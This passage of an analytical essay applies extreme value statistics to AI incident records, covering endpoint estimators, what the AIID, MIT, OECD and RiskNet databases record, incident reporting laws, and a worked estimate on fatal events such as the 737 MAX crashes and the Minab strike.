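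The sample sizes above apply only if the GPD holds up to the endpoint, including the part of the tail beyond the largest observation.

For any distribution with no upper limit, let T be the value that one draw in 150,000 exceeds. Truncating the distribution at T gives a second distribution whose upper endpoint is T. If 1,500 incidents are drawn from the unlimited distribution, the chance that none exceeds T is (1 − 1/150,000)^1,500, or 99%. Whenever none does, the sample has exactly the same probabilities as one from the truncated distribution.

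No test can reliably tell these two distributions apart. If a test wrongly reports a limit in at most 5% of samples from the unlimited distribution, it can correctly report one in at most 5%/0.99, or 5.05%, of samples from the truncated distribution. Ignoring the data and reporting a limit at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. Collecting more records doesn't solve the problem, because the same argument works with a higher cut-off. For 1.5 million incidents, T would be the value that one draw in 150 million exceeds.

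If losses above $10,000 follow a power law with α = 1, then T is $1.5 billion, while the largest of 1,500 losses would typically be around $15 million. An insurer would want to know whether losses stop at $1.5 billion, but can learn almost nothing about that from 1,500 records.

A similar argument rules out a finite upper bound that is valid for every distribution. Any distribution, even one that never exceeds 1, can be changed so that one draw in 150,000 is an enormous event, and a sample of 1,500 will again contain none of these events 99% of the time.

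Now suppose a formula gives a valid 95% upper confidence bound for every distribution. If the enormous events lie above some level b, the formula is wrong whenever it returns b or less, so it can do that in at most 5% of samples. But 99% of these samples are the same as samples from the original distribution, so the formula can return b or less in at most 5.05% of samples from the original distribution. Since b can be as large as one likes, the formula has to return infinity about 95% of the time, even when the true endpoint is 1.

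Knowing that some limit exists helps only a little. Deaths can't exceed about eight billion, for example, but the rare events could reach that limit, and a valid bound would then have to be at least that high in about 95% of samples.

The argument is closely related to a result about averages in Bahadur and Savage's *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (1956). A tiny chance of a huge value can move the mean of a distribution anywhere, although most samples will not contain that value. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) states the result this way: there is no bounded confidence interval for the mean without restrictions on the possible distributions. Requiring a finite variance isn't enough. Any test of the mean that keeps its error rate at 5% for all distributions with finite variance also has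 at most a 5% chance of detecting that the proposed mean is wrong.

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* includes the option of putting an upper bound on a mean by assuming a known range for the data. That option isn't available for estimating the largest possible incident, because the top of the range is what is unknown.

Data can still support statements in one direction. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, gives the example of counting the peaks in a distribution. An analyst may be able to say with 95% confidence that there are at least three peaks, but generally can't say there are at most three, because extra peaks could be too small to show in the sample. Donoho's method finds the smallest number of peaks among all distributions reasonably close to the data.

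The upper endpoint has the same asymmetry. It is certainly at least as large as the largest recorded loss, but the records provide no equally certain upper bound. Any number of incidents below a proposed ceiling would be compatible with a higher one, and a single incident above it would refute it.

Incident records can also be used to bound the chance of a new worst incident, whatever the shape of the tail. If n incidents are independent draws from one distribution, an analyst can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one exceeding the largest so far is below about 3/n, or 0.2% for 1,500 incidents. This bound does not limit how much worse the new incident could be.

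### What tests of the domain can show

Analysts often test which domain a tail belongs to before estimating an endpoint. Fraga Alves and colleagues recommend this as a precaution, since the tail may have no endpoint. *Testing Extreme Value Conditions* (Neves and Fraga Alves, 2008) reviews the main tests, which take the Gumbel domain as the null hypothesis and look for departures towards the Weibull or Fréchet domain.

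The Greenwood test uses the ratio G, which is the average squared excess over the threshold divided by the square of the average excess. For a GPD with ξ below 1/2, G tends to 2(1 − ξ)/(1 − 2ξ) as the sample grows. This limit is 2 when ξ is zero, 1.71 when ξ is −0.2 and 2.67 when ξ is 0.2. In the Gumbel domain, √(k/4)(G − 2) approximately follows the standard normal distribution, where k is the number of exceedances. With 100 exceedances, a two-sided 5% test therefore indicates a bounded tail if G is below 1.61.

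Hasofer and Wang proposed another test in 1992. In the version Neves and Fraga Alves give, it is equivalent to using 1/(G − 1), which tends to 1 − 2ξ. With 100 exceedances, it indicates a bounded tail if G is below 1.72. In simulations, Neves and Fraga Alves found it the most powerful of three tests against the Weibull domain, while the Greenwood test barely detected small negative values of ξ. But both tests depend on the data only through G, so the extra power comes entirely from the easier cut-off, which also causes more false alarms. The third test, which compares the largest excess with the average one, produces few false alarms and still has reasonable power, so Neves and Fraga Alves recommend it as a complement to the other two.

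A tail in the Gumbel domain may or may not have a ceiling, so a test that doesn't reject that domain leaves the question open. In *Detecting finiteness in the right endpoint of light-tailed distributions*, Neves and Pereira (2010) developed two tests to distinguish finite from infinite endpoints and applied them to wave heights off Figueira da Foz in Portugal. The tests require conditions that Neves and Pereira describe as restrictive but reasonable. The truncation argument shows why some such conditions are unavoidable.

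A rejection in favour of the Weibull domain is more informative, but it can be wrong about the endpoint when the threshold is too low. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers often use for human mortality, has the same problem as the normal distribution. It has no maximum age, but Belzile and colleagues point out that a GPD fitted to it will tend to have a negative ξ, which approaches zero as the threshold rises. Adding records at a fixed threshold makes the mistake more likely, because the test gets better at detecting a negative ξ that describes only the middle of the tail. An estimate of ξ that keeps rising as the threshold is raised is one warning sign.

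The data may also belong to none of the three domains. Neves and Fraga Alves analysed 36,699 file lengths from an archive of internet traffic, and all three tests clearly rejected the Gumbel domain. Estimates of ξ stayed near 1 over a wide range of thresholds, which would normally suggest a well-behaved heavy tail. But after two further tests, they also rejected the premise that any extreme value law applies. So a stable estimate of ξ from a large sample is not enough to show that the theory fits.

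### Mixed populations and drift

So far we have assumed that all incidents are draws from one distribution. AI records mix several kinds of incident, which can make an unbounded tail look bounded, or the reverse.

In a mixture, the upper endpoint is the highest endpoint of any component, however rare. Suppose that 999 incidents in 1,000 come from products whose losses can't exceed $1 million, and the remaining one comes from systems whose losses have no limit. A record of 1,500 incidents has a 22% chance of containing none from the unlimited group. Losses in that record would appear to stop at $1 million, and every test in the previous section could correctly identify the common group's limit while missing the unlimited group.

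Pooling can also hide limits on losses. Suppose that each loss comes from a different deployment and is equally likely to take any value from zero up to that deployment's limit, and that the limits follow a power law with survival function x^(−α) above 1. The survival function of the pooled losses is then x^(−α)/(α + 1) for x above 1, which is a power law with ξ = 1/α. The pooled record looks like an ordinary heavy tail even though each deployment's losses are bounded. An insurer who covers one deployment could not determine that deployment's limit from the pooled record.

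Drift has similar effects. In a hypothetical five-year record with equal numbers of incidents each year, losses are uniform between zero and a ceiling that doubles every year, from 1 to 16. Within any one year, G would be about 1.33, a clear sign of a bounded tail. For the five years together it would be about 2.37, and with 300 records the Greenwood test would usually indicate a heavy tail. An analyst who raised the threshold to 8 would keep only a tenth of the records, all from the last year, and could then estimate the ceiling of 16 quite accurately, but the ceiling would be 32 the following year.

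The timing of observations can also make the tail look shorter. Belzile and colleagues describe databases that include only people who died between two dates. People who reached old age shortly before the closing date appear only if they died soon afterwards, so short lifetimes are over-represented, and the distortion grows when more people reach old age each year. Statisticians can correct for it because they know the dates. AI incident records would have the same problem if full costs took years to emerge while the number of incidents kept rising, because most of the recorded incidents would be recent and show only a fraction of their final cost. Correcting for this would require knowing how quickly costs emerge and how incidents entered the record. Belzile and colleagues consider collections drawn from news reports and social media unfit for reliable inference, because nobody knows how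 the cases were selected.

### When a smooth tail is a reasonable assumption

A good reply to the truncation and mixture arguments is that they would also rule out almost any other inference beyond the data, because the pattern could always change completely just outside the observed range. Statisticians routinely assume some regularity for this reason. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* notes that there is usually no informative confidence band for a completely arbitrary curve, so one has to restrict the curve, for example by limiting how rough it can be. Few people would want engineers who plan for floods to stop making a comparable assumption about the tail.

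To estimate an endpoint, the analyst has to assume that the observed part of the tail determines the unobserved part, and whether that is reasonable depends on the subject. Ordinary smoothness isn't enough, since a smooth curve can carry a tiny probability very far out. For a river the assumption is plausible, at least over some range, because great floods mostly come from the same rain and the same catchment as ordinary ones. It is harder to defend for AI. A chatbot that invents a refund policy and a defect in a foundation model that hits thousands of firms at once have different causes, so we can learn little about the losses from one by studying the losses from the other. A proof about rivers may include a rare class of much larger events only as an artificial device, but the possibility of such a class is close to what people disagree about with AI.

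The assumption would be more credible if estimates of ξ stayed about the same when the analyst raised the threshold or split the data by year or type of system. It would also be more credible if a curve fitted to the early years predicted how many later incidents exceed a given level. These checks would need a record with known rules for inclusion. Each split also leaves fewer exceedances per group, and every group tested separately would need the 740 exceedances required for ξ = −0.1.

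Even then, the checks cover only the range of the data. To exclude a rare class of larger events, the analyst needs to know how the harm arises. For instance, if an AI agent can pay only from one account with a fixed balance, and the bank blocks overdrafts, the direct loss from its payments can't exceed that balance. This bound comes from the bank's controls, so it holds only while they work.

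## What AI incident databases record about severity

The main public collections of AI incidents mostly record severity as a category or rating, and seldom as a number of deaths or dollars. They contain thousands of incidents, but the methods described so far need severity as an amount.

### Four collections and why their totals differ

The AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects news reports and other public documents about harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) notes that the incident numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July.

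The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's incidents and rate their severity. It adds no incidents of its own, and its front page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, gives a total of 1,600. Two larger collections, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and the *RiskNet* dataset (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), use software to find incidents in the news.

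| Collection | What one entry is | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An event with alleged harm or near harm | Numbered up to 1,618 (July 2026) |
| MIT tracker | An AIID incident, with ratings added | 1,600 |
| OECD monitor | An event that caused harm, or plausibly could | About 18,489 (October 2026) |
| RiskNet | A group of news reports that appear to describe one event | 54,386 (events up to 2025) |

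The OECD monitor is larger than AIID partly because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so. Six of its 16 entries dated 19 October 2026 were hazards, including a planned data centre in Nova Scotia and a warning about superintelligence from Elon Musk and other AI leaders.

The database also contains many duplicates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched it for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

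RiskNet draws on far more news than the other collections. About two-thirds of the 264,776 reports behind its incidents come from a licensed collection of Chinese news, while AIID and a similar public collection supply only about 6,000. Its software also tends to split one incident into several. In a test on 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups. If it overcounted at the same rate on the full collection, the true total would be closer to 40,000. The count also depends heavily on the rule for grouping reports. Zhang and colleagues' software adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there. When they tried a looser rule, which needed only a chain of matches, one group contained more than 260,000 reports.

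Even in AIID, where people do the grouping, one entry can stand for one harm or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues also ran their self-harm search there and found 12 matching entries for 2025. A language model estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two entries about chatbot use in general. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the true number at about 4 million, based on OpenAI's published usage figures.

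One harm can also appear in two entries. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) allows one entry for a coordinated campaign and another for a single event within it, and the same report can support both. An analyst who treats the two entries as independent draws counts part of the harm twice.

### The severity ratings in the MIT export

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* analyses an export of the MIT tracker dated 10 June 2026, which holds 1,498 incidents. The tracker covers ten kinds of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each incident has three ratings for each kind, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that a model infers from the description. That makes 30 ratings per incident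 and 44,940 in all.

Few incidents reach the top of the scale. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. Ratings for environmental harm are even more concentrated at the low end. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, an older page of the tracker, reports that only one incident had scored above 1 for direct environmental damage.

The levels run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type in the negligible level, so many of the 1,166 may have involved no financial loss. The export also contains ratings of 0, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* treats as no recorded severity in its main analysis. The tracker has since added categories for psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation.

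The meaning of a 5 depends on the cut-offs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives a version of the scale adapted from work by Simon Mylius, who developed the tracker's rating tool. In that version, a catastrophic incident kills more than a million people or causes a financial loss of at least $100 billion. If the tracker used the same cut-offs, ten AI incidents would each have directly cost $100 billion or more, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker's cut-offs are lower or the model rated some incidents too high, and an insurer can't tell which from the ratings alone.

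### How reliable the ratings are

The model rates severity from a structured summary of the reported harms, which excludes the original articles' commentary because it had led to errors. In spot checks reported in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), roughly 20% of the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points. A few differed by much more, in some cases because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent.

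The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later pilot that compared eight language models with human reviewers. Two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm each. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The update classes this as only "fair". Several models agreed with the reviewers' final ratings at least that well, but this is weak evidence that the models are accurate because the reviewers' agreement with each other was so low.

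The pilot provides even less information about the top of the scale. The researchers chose the pilot's ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk rather than different levels of severity, and a random sample of ten would probably include none rated 5 for direct financial harm. According to the update, language models can also cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, which would hide extreme cases. Only ten incidents are rated 5 for direct financial harm, so five wrong ratings could reduce that number to five or raise it to 15.

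Human raters have also had trouble judging severity. Before the tracker existed, annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rated a small set of incidents from the AI Incident Database. The database's *CSETv0* page lists 6 incidents with severe harm and 16 whose severity was unclear or unknown.

### Why a rating scale has a maximum

The upper endpoint of a five-point severity scale is 5 however severe incidents are, so the ratings add little to an estimate of it. When the ten largest ratings are all 5, the endpoint estimator of Fraga Alves and Neves returns exactly 5 for any k up to 5. With k = 6, if the next two ratings are 4s, it returns about 5.3, which is not a possible rating on the scale.

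The limit law for maxima doesn't apply to such data either. About one incident in 150 is rated 5 for direct financial harm, so the largest of 700 ratings would be a 5 about 99% of the time. As the number of incidents grows, the maximum converges to a single value, and the theorem excludes that case.

The top level is also open-ended. On the survey's version of the scale, an incident that killed two million people and one that killed everyone alive would both get a 5, as would losses of $100 billion and $10 trillion. Statisticians call such data censored, because the analyst knows only that the harm lies above some figure. An estimate of the endpoint depends on the differences among incidents rated 5, which the scale does not record.

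Ratings with published cut-offs could still support a rough estimate of the tail below the top level. Suppose 100 incidents cost more than $10 million and ten of them cost more than $1 billion. A power law that fits both counts has a very heavy tail (α = 0.5). But the counts would be the same if no loss could exceed $2 billion, so they can't show whether the tail has a limit.

### Where the databases hold amounts

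The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives financial loss and the number of people affected as examples of what may be quantifiable, and reputational harm as an example of what is harder to quantify. But the OECD's incident monitor labels each entry with a type of harm, such as "Economic/Property", and any amount appears only in the text.

AIID editors fill in a title, a date, a short description, the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The guide lists no separate field for deaths or financial losses, so these figures appear only in the prose. RiskNet's software extracts the type of harm and a severity category. RiskNet also assigns each incident one of the four risk levels in the EU AI Act. These levels describe how strictly the law treats a kind of system, not how much harm an incident did. The model that assigned them was right about 54% of the time in tests.

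The MIT export has fields for numbers of people. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* mentions these fields but doesn't use them or report how many incidents have entries in them.

The titles of recent AIID incidents suggest that figures for losses or deaths are rare. Atherton lists 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026, and only eight of their titles include a sum of money. The sums range from about $2,000 to $75 million, but the largest is the proceeds of several scam networks, not the loss from one event. Some titles mention deaths, but none includes a death toll.

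Collecting the 740 exceedances needed to detect a bounded tail with ξ = −0.1 would take about 23 years at eight sums a quarter, even if every sum were above the threshold. The reports behind the titles contain more figures, but someone would have to extract them and decide whether each is a loss, a ransom demand, a court claim or an estimate.

### How incidents enter the record

AIID relies mainly on press reports. Its editor, Atherton, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow, diffuse ones.

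This bias can change the shape of the tail. Suppose harms follow a power law with α = 1.5, and the chance that a harm is recorded rises with the square root of its size. The recorded harms then follow a heavier-tailed power law, with α = 1. The distortion disappears above any size beyond which every harm is reported, which is a good reason to use a high threshold. The press probably covers nearly every fatal crash of a self-driving car, but it is much less likely to learn of every large loss that a company has reason to keep quiet.

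Editors' interests also affect what the database contains. Fifteen of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated media around an election there and searched local coverage for earlier cases. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Incidents can take years to enter the database. Of the 144 new incidents with a date, 53 happened before 2026, including two that happened in 2020. The known severity of an incident can also change after it is entered, because editors add later reports of more victims or corrected figures to the same entry. A rating from June 2026 therefore reflects what the press had reported by then. For a recent incident, those reports may cover only a small part of the final harm.

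AIID also records near harm, where something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor's guide gives the example of a bank employee who stops a victim from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. Such cases are useful for preventing accidents, but an analyst estimating the tail of actual harm has to remove them. Ratings can make this difficult, because the highest level of CSET's earlier scale, for example, covered events in which people died or were almost killed.

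### A power law for news coverage

Zhang and colleagues report that the number of news reports per incident in RiskNet follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53. This describes media coverage rather than harm, so it doesn't show how severe the worst AI incident could be. About 30% of RiskNet's incidents have a single report, the average is 4.87 and the most reported incident has 151.

If 2.53 is the exponent of the probability density, as is usual, then ξ is about 0.65 and the tail has no upper limit. That would mean only that some incidents get far more coverage than others. A fake video of a celebrity can get more coverage than a fraud that costs a family its savings.

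The largest group has 151 reports, but that size may be a product of the method. For each report, the software looked for matches among the 150 most similar reports by full text and the 150 most similar by extracted details. A group of 151 is exactly one report plus 150 others. The two lists can differ, so a larger group was possible, but the coincidence suggests that the search settings limited the size of the biggest groups. An upper endpoint estimated from these data might therefore reflect those settings rather than a limit on the incidents themselves.

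### Different causes and changing systems

The incidents in the MIT export have little in common beyond the involvement of AI:

| Type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 |
| Misinformation | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 112 |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 |

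About half of the incidents in the tracker were intentional, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Scammers look for ways to take more money, whereas a navigation failure is accidental, so there is little reason to expect their losses to have the same tail. Analyzing intentional and unintentional incidents together can make a bounded tail look unbounded, or the reverse. Separating them leaves small groups, the largest with only 567 incidents. A threshold that kept the top tenth of that group would leave about 57 exceedances, if every incident had a recorded loss amount.

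The mix of incidents has also changed quickly. Before 2023, AIID incidents most often involved systems such as self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, Booth reports, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than those three combined. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

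A product can also become safer while its total harm grows. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable answers in about 60% of conversations about self-harm in early 2024, but only about 8% in late 2025. Over the same two years, the estimated number of weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from 34 million to 243 million. They concluded that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, although the rate per conversation nearly halved. More conversations also mean more chances of an extreme outcome, so the worst case on record could become more severe even while the rate of harm falls.

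*Defining an "AI Incident"* describes the AI Incident Database's criteria as adaptive and its set of rules as growing. A trend in the record can therefore come from changes in the technology, its users, press coverage or the editors' rules.

### What mandatory reporting would add

Laws that require companies to report incidents could solve some of these problems. California's SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that build the most advanced models. Its thresholds are unusually precise. Two of them are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and more than $1 billion in property damage (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 2027.

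A fixed threshold with a legal duty to report everything above it is close to what the generalized Pareto method requires. In most cases, SB 53 and the EU AI Act also require companies to report only incidents that caused actual harm, which would keep most near-misses out of the data. But SB 53's threshold is very high. Even if the ceiling were fairly close to the threshold, with ξ = −0.4, an analyst would have to wait for about 40 AI incidents that each did more than $1 billion in property damage.

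The EU AI Act covers many more systems and less severe incidents, but it is less precise about amounts of harm. For example, it counts "serious harm to a person's health" as a serious incident, which Gomez and colleagues point out gives developers no measurable threshold. Reports go to national authorities or to the EU's AI Office, depending on the kind of system, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require public disclosure either. Regulators might eventually have better data than researchers and insurers, but each regulator would have only part of it.

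Developers may also not know how severe an incident was. Gomez and colleagues observe that a developer can see its model help someone with a weapon but not what that person does next. If only developers are required to report incidents, their reports could therefore lack any figure for the harm.

Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together when they share a root cause, as EU rules for financial firms already require. Their example is the sexualised images that users made with xAI's chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, but together they might rate a 4 or 5. Grouping would help regulators notice such harms, but it would also change what counts as one incident and therefore the largest value in the record. Recording the amount of harm from each incident as well as the group total would let an analyst estimate the tail with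 or without grouping.

The rules for financial firms also use lower thresholds than SB 53, including 100,000 affected clients, disruption lasting more than 24 hours and a financial impact above €100,000. Similar thresholds for AI would produce far more records, and these would include loss amounts. An insurer could then check whether estimates of ξ stay stable as the threshold rises from €100,000 towards the losses that matter for its solvency.

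## A trial estimate on AI incidents with documented deaths and losses

A few large incidents are documented well enough to try one of the endpoint estimators by hand. The calculation is only an illustration, because the lists below are short and the incidents on them have little in common and were chosen because they are well known. It can still show how much the answer depends on decisions such as what counts as AI and what counts as one event.

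### Ten fatal events

Two of the deadliest candidates are crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In each case a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data, so it was conventional software by most definitions. The AI Incident Database (AIID) includes the crashes anyway. Its stated reason for using flexible criteria is that there are no clear lines between algorithms and intelligence. AIID lists both crashes as a single incident, and the MIT tracker inherits that grouping.

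Crashes of automated cars kill far fewer people at a time. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Three drivers died in Teslas with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, in Williston, Florida (2016), Mountain View, California (2018) and Delray Beach, Florida (2019). US investigators found that automation and inattentive drivers both contributed to all four crashes.

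Atherton's earlier roundup of incidents that AIID added between February and April 2026 includes three more deaths in which a chatbot allegedly played a role. A California teenager died of an overdose after reportedly asking ChatGPT for guidance on drug use. A Colorado man died after conversations in which, a lawsuit alleges, ChatGPT romanticised suicide. A person in Florida died by suicide after Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced their delusions.

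The same roundup includes a school shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police after ChatGPT flagged the attacker's violent chats. The shooting is not on the list because the allegation concerns the company's decision more than harm done by its model.

The tenth event is the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm in conflicts, includes the strike in its database. Atherton's discussion of AIID's new incidents covers fake footage from the war but not the strike.

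| Event | Deaths | Database | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air Flight 610 | 189 | AIID | Absent (conventional software) |
| Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 | 157 | AIID, in the same entry | Absent (conventional software) |
| Minab school strike | 157 | Airwars | Disputed |
| Four crashes of automated cars | 1 each | AIID | Accepted, alongside human error |
| Three deaths after chatbot use | 1 each | AIID | Alleged |

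### The Minab strike

Even the death toll took months to settle. Iranian authorities at first gave a figure of at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch. In April the local prosecutor lowered an earlier count of 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Amnesty International also gives 156. Airwars counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children, and has identified all 157 by name. The table uses 157, which is also the UN fact-finding mission's figure.

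AI's role is harder to establish. US forces chose targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that several press reports cite US officials who blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg published the most detailed of these reports, which is summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Maven then included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

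Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Some of the reporting is consistent with this. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that US officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, an error that could have happened without AI. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, but the software could still have contributed. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

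The dispute may outlast the investigation, because one analyst could classify Minab as a failure of old records and another as a failure of the system that turned those records into targets within minutes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies existing military tasks.

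### The estimate for deaths

With k = 3, the estimator of Fraga Alves and Neves simplifies to

x̂ = X(1) + 0.585 X(4) − 0.322 X(5) − 0.263 X(6),

where X(1) is the largest value, X(4) the fourth largest, and so on. In order, the death tolls are 189, 157, 157 and then seven ones, which gives

x̂ = 189 + 0.585 × 1 − 0.322 × 1 − 0.263 × 1 = 189.

The estimated ceiling equals the largest toll on the list because the fourth, fifth and sixth values are equal, which leaves no gaps to add to that toll. Fraga Alves and Neves show that their estimate lies above the sample maximum with probability one, but their result assumes continuous quantities, which never tie.

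A ceiling of 189 deaths is not a safe basis for planning, because a similar fault in a larger airliner with more seats could kill more people.

Errors in the smaller tolls barely change the estimate. Adding the British Columbia shooting with a toll of, say, ten would raise it by about five. The uncertainty over Minab has no effect, because all its published tolls are above one and below 189.

### Changing what counts

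The next table shows several variations of the list. For comparison, it also includes the old rule for uniform data, which takes the largest value and adds the gap between it and the second largest.

| List | Values used for k = 3 (largest; fourth to sixth) | k = 3 estimate | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten events | 189; 1, 1, 1 | 189 | 221 |
| The two 737 MAX crashes count as one event | 346; 1, 1, 1 | 346 | 535 |
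| Without conventional software | 157; 1, 1, 1 | 157 | 313 |
| Without disputed or alleged AI roles | 189; 1, 1, 1 | 189 | 221 |
| Without either | Only four events remain | None | 1 |

In every row with enough events, the k = 3 estimate equals the largest toll on the list. Removing Minab and the three chatbot cases doesn't change the estimate, because the Lion Air crash still has the largest toll. The disputed role of AI at Minab therefore matters only if the 737 MAX crashes are excluded. In that case, removing Minab reduces the largest toll to one death, since every remaining event killed one person.

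The two MAX crashes could reasonably count as one incident or two. They had the same cause, so they are not independent draws. But they happened more than four months apart, on different airlines, and grounding the aircraft after the first would have prevented the second. The manufacturer's insurer might care about the total loss from one defect, while an airline's insurer would care about the loss from one flight.

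An analyst has to apply the chosen rule to the whole list. Grouping by cause would arguably also merge the three Tesla crashes, and perhaps the two ChatGPT cases. Making both merges would leave six events, with tolls of 346, 157, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and an estimate of about 347. The extra merging barely changes the estimate because it doesn't affect the largest event.

The Minab toll also depends on what counts as the incident. The figure of 157 covers the school and the pharmacy next to it. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also struck 12 other structures in the adjacent military compound, and O'Connor reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. If the whole day's use of Maven counted as one incident, the toll could be much higher and would include deaths that the attackers intended.

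Insurers have to decide in advance which losses count as a single event. A policy's aggregation clause sets this, and so determines how often the limit and deductible apply. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers covering AI consider specifying what makes several losses one event. Two insurers with the same claims records but different clauses could get different estimates of the worst event.

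A looser definition of AI would add events as well as remove them. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship had a computerised combat system called Aegis, but investigators blamed human error, and there was no AI to speak of at the time, as O'Connor points out. An analyst who admits MCAS because it was automated would need a reason to leave Aegis out. With Flight 655 on the list, the four largest tolls are 290, 189, 157 and 157, and the estimate becomes

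x̂ = 290 + 0.585 × 157 − 0.322 × 1 − 0.263 × 1 = 381.

Most of the increase from 189 comes from the new maximum, which adds 101. The remaining 91 comes from a toll of 157 moving into fourth place, where the formula uses it. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the largest event, but it can also jump when a smaller event changes rank.

### Changing the estimator

The choice of method matters too. Applied to the same ten events, the methods give these results:

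| Method | Estimated maximum deaths |
|---|---|
| Fraga Alves and Neves, k = 3 | 189 |
| Fraga Alves and Neves, k = 2 | 254 |
| Gap rule | 221 |
| GPD, fitted to the three largest tolls above a threshold of 1 | 189 |
| Moment estimator, k = 3 | 6 |
| GPD, fitted to all ten tolls above a threshold of 0 | No upper limit |

The moment estimator's estimate is impossible, because three of the events killed more than 150 people each. The usual repair is to substitute the largest observation, so this estimator also gives 189. The finite estimates then range from 189 to 254. Redefining the events produces a much wider range, from 157 to 346.

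The margin is smaller on some of the other lists. Without the 737 MAX crashes, the gap rule gives a ceiling of 313 deaths and the k = 3 estimator gives 157, so switching methods doubles the answer. A single change of definition has only a slightly larger effect, moving the k = 3 estimate by a factor of 2.2 at most. The difference is clearer when two changes are combined, since the gap rule gives a ceiling of one death when the list excludes both conventional software and disputed roles.

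The last row of the table is a more serious exception. Lowering the threshold to zero adds the seven incidents with one death each, and fitting these together with the three much larger tolls gives a strongly positive ξ, so the curve has no endpoint. Changing the definitions affects the estimate more than switching between methods that give a finite upper bound, but not more than choosing whether to allow an infinite one.

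### The money list falls short

The candidates for financial losses do not yield six comparable values, so there is no proper k = 3 estimate for money. Three of them have well-documented figures:

- Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, when faulty software sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. This was conventional software, with no AI involved.
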